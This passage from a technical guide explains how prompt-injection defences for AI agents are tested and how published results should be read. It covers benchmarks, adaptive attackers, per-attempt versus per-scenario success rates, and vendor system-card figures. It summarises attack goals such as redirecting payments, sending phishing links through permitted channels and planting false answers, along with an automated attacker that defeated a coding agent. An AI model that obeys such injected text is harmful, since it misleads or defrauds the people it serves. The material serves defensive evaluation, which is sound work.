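APEX reduced attack success to zero on five benchmarks and to 0.56 per cent on a sixth. Removing the contract check let 57.6 per cent of attacks succeed on ASB, and removing the probes let 6.5 per cent succeed on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. On AgentDojo, APEX completed 86.6 per cent of ordinary tasks, about two percentage points less than the undefended agent. Building the probes and recovering from blocked calls require extra work by a language model.

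APEX's security result on AgentDojo is weak evidence by itself, because spotlighting, which adaptive attacks have defeated, let only 0.16 per cent of attacks through in the same test. APEX's attack success rate also stayed at zero under three adaptive attacks, one for each kind of tool it protects, which is better evidence. But a model still has to interpret the request correctly when it writes the contract. A contract also can't fully express a request such as "do the tasks in this email", because the user has left the choice of actions to the email's author.

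### Asking the user

Several of these systems ask the user to decide when a rule can't. A user who reads the question carefully can stop an email to the wrong person or the deletion of an important message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider answering these questions a small burden at a desktop computer, where the user expects the action and can see it in full, but a larger one through a voice interface. Even a careful user can miss private data encoded in characters that the screen doesn't display. If the assistant runs computer commands, most users wouldn't understand what they were approving.

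Willison also warns that people who constantly receive approval requests may start saying yes to everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. If an assistant asked ten questions a day and one in 500 came from an attack, the user would see a hostile request only once every 50 days on average, and would approve legitimate ones in between. Neither Willison nor Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured how quickly people stop reading the requests, so a builder would have to test this with real users.

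It helps to ask the user for approval less often. CaMeL can send a message to a known address without asking, and Progent asks only about new permissions. Specific questions also help. "Approve this payment?" gives the user little to judge, but "This account number appears only in today's email. Pay it?" gives them a reason to phone the supplier.

### Wrong answers and permitted actions

An agent can obey every restriction and still do what an attacker wants. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply, which recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, through a permitted channel, in some cases to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value come from a document that the attacker could edit.

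The other designs have the same limit. Costa and colleagues note that an email can make FIDES's quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Shi, He and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that change only the agent's text. An attacker may also be able to steer the agent from one permitted value to another. If two suppliers' accounts are on record, ROPE's recipient check would accept either, even if the agent pays the wrong supplier.

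A restriction can contribute to a mistake even when there is no attack. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The agent judged a payment suspicious by its size alone and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the agent had read nothing untrusted.

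The travel assistant could make a similar mistake. The user has asked for a calendar entry, so a plan fixed in advance would include one, and creating it sends no private data. If the quarantined model takes the opening time from the forum post, CaMeL tags "noon" as outside text. The museum's timetable is also outside text, so a policy that refused all such values would block the correct time too. A policy that accepts them lets the assistant book the visit for noon.

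## Testing a defence and reading the results

An assistant that books the museum visit for noon has broken none of its restrictions, so the defence would pass a test that checks only for forbidden actions. A test's result depends on what its designers count as a failure, and they should decide that before running any attacks.

### Setting up a test

The designers also need to state what the attacker controls. A stranger who can only send email is a different threat from a supplier whose files go straight into the company's document store, and a defence may stop one but not the other. A plan for the agent that pays invoices might look like this:

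| Part of the test | Choice for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| What the attacker can write | Emails from outside addresses, and their attachments |
| What the attacker can't change | The supplier database, the system prompt and the software |
| What the attacker knows | Nothing about the defence in one round, everything except passwords and keys in the next |
| Outcomes that count as a successful attack | A payment to an unconfirmed account, or an answer that gives a false account number |
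| Ordinary tasks | Paying genuine invoices, including one from a supplier that really has changed banks |
| Harmless text that may set off a filter | Payment instructions on a real invoice, a newsletter article about prompt injection |

The testers then run the same attacks with the defence off and on. Without the first run, they might credit the defence for attacks that failed only because the agent couldn't do what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and noted that weak ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Testers can check whether an agent is capable of the attacker's task by giving it that task as an ordinary request from the user.

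An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also run ordinary tasks without an attack. They record how many tasks the agent completes, how many harmless documents the defence flags, and how much extra time and money the defence takes. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) proposes also counting how often the agent asks the user for approval, because an attacker can try to deceive the user too.

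The last step is to repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows the defence and can revise an attack after it fails. Many published tests leave this step out.

### What two benchmarks contain

AgentDojo simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and invented data such as an inbox or a list of bank transactions. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file. One of the attacker's goals in the same setting is to have as much money as possible sent to another account. The attacker's text goes in places where an outsider could plausibly write, and every ordinary task in a setting meets every attacker's goal:

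| Setting | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases combine 27 goals with 97 tasks, and the main comparison of models used the same generic attack wording in every case, so the cases are less varied than 629 independent ones would be.

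After each test case, a program inspects the simulated accounts and messages to decide the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three measures: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker's goal is met. A defence that stops attacks by abandoning the user's task scores poorly on the second measure.

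AgentDojo has also grown. *AutoPI* (2026) reports 949 cases for version 1.2.2, so AgentDojo scores in two papers may come from different sets of tests.

AgentDojo tests agents that act, whereas *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) presents a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. Each of its 847 cases contains a user's question, a retrieved text with an attack in it, and a description of how a secure model should respond. The researchers wrote 200 basic attacks and produced the other 647 by varying them. The attacks span five categories, including explicit commands and attempts to extract private data, and three levels of sophistication. The benchmark also includes 500 harmless texts for measuring false alarms.

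They used the benchmark to test a defence with three layers, adding one at a time. The table shows averages over seven models.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless texts flagged | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Filter on retrieved text | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and stricter prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, stricter prompt and check on the reply | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

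Measuring each layer separately is good practice, and it showed that false alarms fell as the number of layers increased. They fell because the check on the reply let the system recover some harmless texts that the filter had flagged. Most false alarms came from text that resembles instructions, such as technical manuals.

The 8.7 per cent is much weaker evidence about a current agent. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, date from 2023, and the set of attacks was fixed. The figure for ordinary performance comes partly from MMLU and HellaSwag, two general multiple-choice tests that involve no retrieval or tools. None of the five categories covers a plain false statement, so a system could pass all 847 cases and still repeat a false claim that the museum opens at noon.

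### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In a static test, developers can study the attacks while they build the defence. Even if they don't deliberately tune the defence to those attacks, they will tend to keep the versions that score well. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), most defences have still been tested only against the fixed attacks that benchmarks supply.

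Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. In a June 2026 review, Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the original tests had measured resistance to a known list of attacks, and that readers had taken the results as evidence that the defences would also withstand new ones. (The review's abstract gives the 90 per cent figure for all twelve defences, but its main text correctly has "most".)

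Narisetty and colleagues argue that in mid-2026 most of the evidence for defences that restrict an agent's actions, such as CaMeL and Progent, also came from static tests. Progent's developers had tested adaptive attacks, which succeeded roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time, but outsiders had not run one standard test on all such systems. ROPE and APEX, released later that year, both include some adaptive tests by their own developers.

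The reviewers then ran a small trial of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. The reviewers wrote one adaptive attack by hand against the policy-writing model, the only part of Progent that an attacker might be able to manipulate. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

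| Setting | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack had a low success rate against Progent, but the attack was probably weak. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the fixed attack, so a well-made adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. This one succeeded less often on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. They accept that the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

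The workspace results can't be used to compare defences, because the agent ignored the attacks even without one. The trial used only eight ordinary tasks in each setting and left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops. It did not include an automated search for better attacks, or attacks that use only permitted actions. The reviewers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

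In this trial, Progent reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under fixed attacks from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Progent's developers had found little loss with GPT-4o, so the small model's policies may partly explain the drop.

*AutoDojo*, also from June 2026, provides somewhat stronger evidence because it used an automated attacker against ten defences. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of these except Progent. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones succeed. Attacks were considerably more successful when the user's request left details open.

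### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from late 2025 on a benchmark of "very strong" attacks by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time when the attacker had ten tries, and 63.0 per cent of the time with a hundred.

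If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.047, this gives about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The reported figures are lower, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios and keep failing in the hard ones. If *p*ₛ is the chance of success in scenario *s*, and there are *N* scenarios, the average becomes

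$$P_k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}(1-p_s)^k$$

For more than one attempt, this is lower than the result of the first formula for the same average *p*, unless all the scenarios are equally hard. Suppose, for example, that attacks never work in 37 per cent of scenarios and that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in the rest.

| Attempts | Reported | Every attempt equally likely to succeed | 37% of scenarios immune |
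|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The close fit doesn't prove that any scenario is immune. The 37 per cent comes from the last reported figure, and other mixtures would fit too. Attempts may also resemble each other, so when one fails, the next is likely to fail for the same reason.

A later test shows the same unevenness directly. In Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded, all in one scenario. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, we would expect at least one success in about nine of them.

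The number of attempts a builder needs to consider depends on the agent. Someone who leaves a comment on the museum's web page may get one try, while someone who can email an invoice agent every day gets hundreds, although repeated attempts make the attacker easier to notice. A single text can also reach many agents. If an email works 0.1 per cent of the time and goes to 1,000 inboxes that agents read, it will succeed about once on average.

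Readers also need to check whether a percentage counts attempts or scenarios. In a separate test of Opus 4.5 in a web browser, Anthropic reported that 1.4 per cent of individual attempts succeeded with its improved safeguards. This figure is a rate per attempt, so it can't be compared with the 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's recent cards use a Gray Swan benchmark made from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. *AutoPI* notes that Google and OpenAI also report results on it. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, using figures from the Opus 5 card and the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1.

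| Model | July: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | September: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Best model from another company | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

Opus 5's figure more than doubled in two months on a benchmark with the same name, but Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the September tests ran with extra safety filters. The attacks also don't change once Gray Swan has chosen them. Models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because people wrote attacks with those models in mind. The September card leaves these models out.

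These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in an alignment test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies to injection tests.

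Results for OpenAI's previous generation show why figures from different benchmarks can't be compared. The first column below comes from OpenAI's own tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the second from Anthropic's July card.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average success rate | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
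|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the safest of the three in one column and the least safe in the other. Both sets of results can be accurate, because the tests used different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts. On the benchmark that tested both Luna and Opus 5, attacks succeeded about 22 times as often against Luna. A buyer who instead compared OpenAI's 2.94 per cent for Luna with Anthropic's 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 would conclude that the two models were about equally robust.

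One model's results can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. These last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of computer use had 14 scenarios, so they are probably the shares of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

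Coding agents can still be vulnerable to a stronger attacker. The September card includes results for a new version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained for longer on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 2.68 per cent with the older version to 90.93 per cent with the new one. Adding a detector that inspects tool results reduced the new version's success rate to 18.21 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

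Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, since a real attacker usually couldn't practise on the exact tasks. That is a fair reason not to expect 90 per cent in ordinary use, but the jump still shows that the earlier figure depended heavily on the attacker's skill. Anthropic had presented the earlier test as adaptive, but Gray Swan had trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and run it unchanged on the new ones, so it had adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5.

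The September card also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. When Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests blocks a request to a new model, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, 56.87 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, all through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A builder who tested Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed this problem.

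A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some uncertainty. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios. If the true share of vulnerable scenarios were *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen ones would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 110 scenarios, this chance falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 2.7 per cent, so the test can't rule out smaller values of *p*. The attackers also developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and new attacks might succeed more often.

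### Testing after release

A test result applies to one version of a system, but models, tools, filters and attacks change after release. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps testing the Gemini features in Gmail, Docs and its other office software.

Google collects new attacks from its own security testers, automated attackers, outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, record its technique and effect, and assign someone to deal with it. A program then generates variations. Google trains its detection models on some of these and reserves others for testing.

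How quickly a defence can be repaired depends on its type. Google can edit a configuration to change fixed rules, such as which tools may follow one another or when the user must confirm an action. Retraining a detector takes longer, so a new rule can protect the system until the retraining is finished.

Google measures an improvement by simulating attacks on complete applications with a standard set of test files, once with the new defence on and once with it off. This is the same comparison as in a test before release, and testing the whole application can reveal interactions like the one between Anthropic's filter and its older model. The account describes the process but gives no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how much protection the defences provide. Variations on known attacks are also likely to resemble them, so the search for new ones has to continue.

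A small team can do a simpler version of this by saving every attack that has worked, together with the ordinary tasks and the harmless texts that caused false alarms, and rerunning them all whenever the model, prompt, tools or filters change. Someone will still need to look for new attacks, since a saved collection is a static test.

### Questions for a published claim

- What could the attacker write, and how much did the attacker know about the defence?
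- Which outcomes counted as a successful attack, and did they include false answers?
- How often did the same attacks succeed on the same agent with the defence off?
- Did the attacker adjust to this particular defence, or reuse attacks made for another system?
- Does the percentage count attempts or scenarios, and how many attempts did the attacker get?
- With no attack present, how many ordinary tasks did the agent complete, and how many harmless documents did the defence flag?
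- Which model, benchmark version, setting and safeguards did the test use, and do they match the agent in question?
- Who ran the test, and do they sell the defence?
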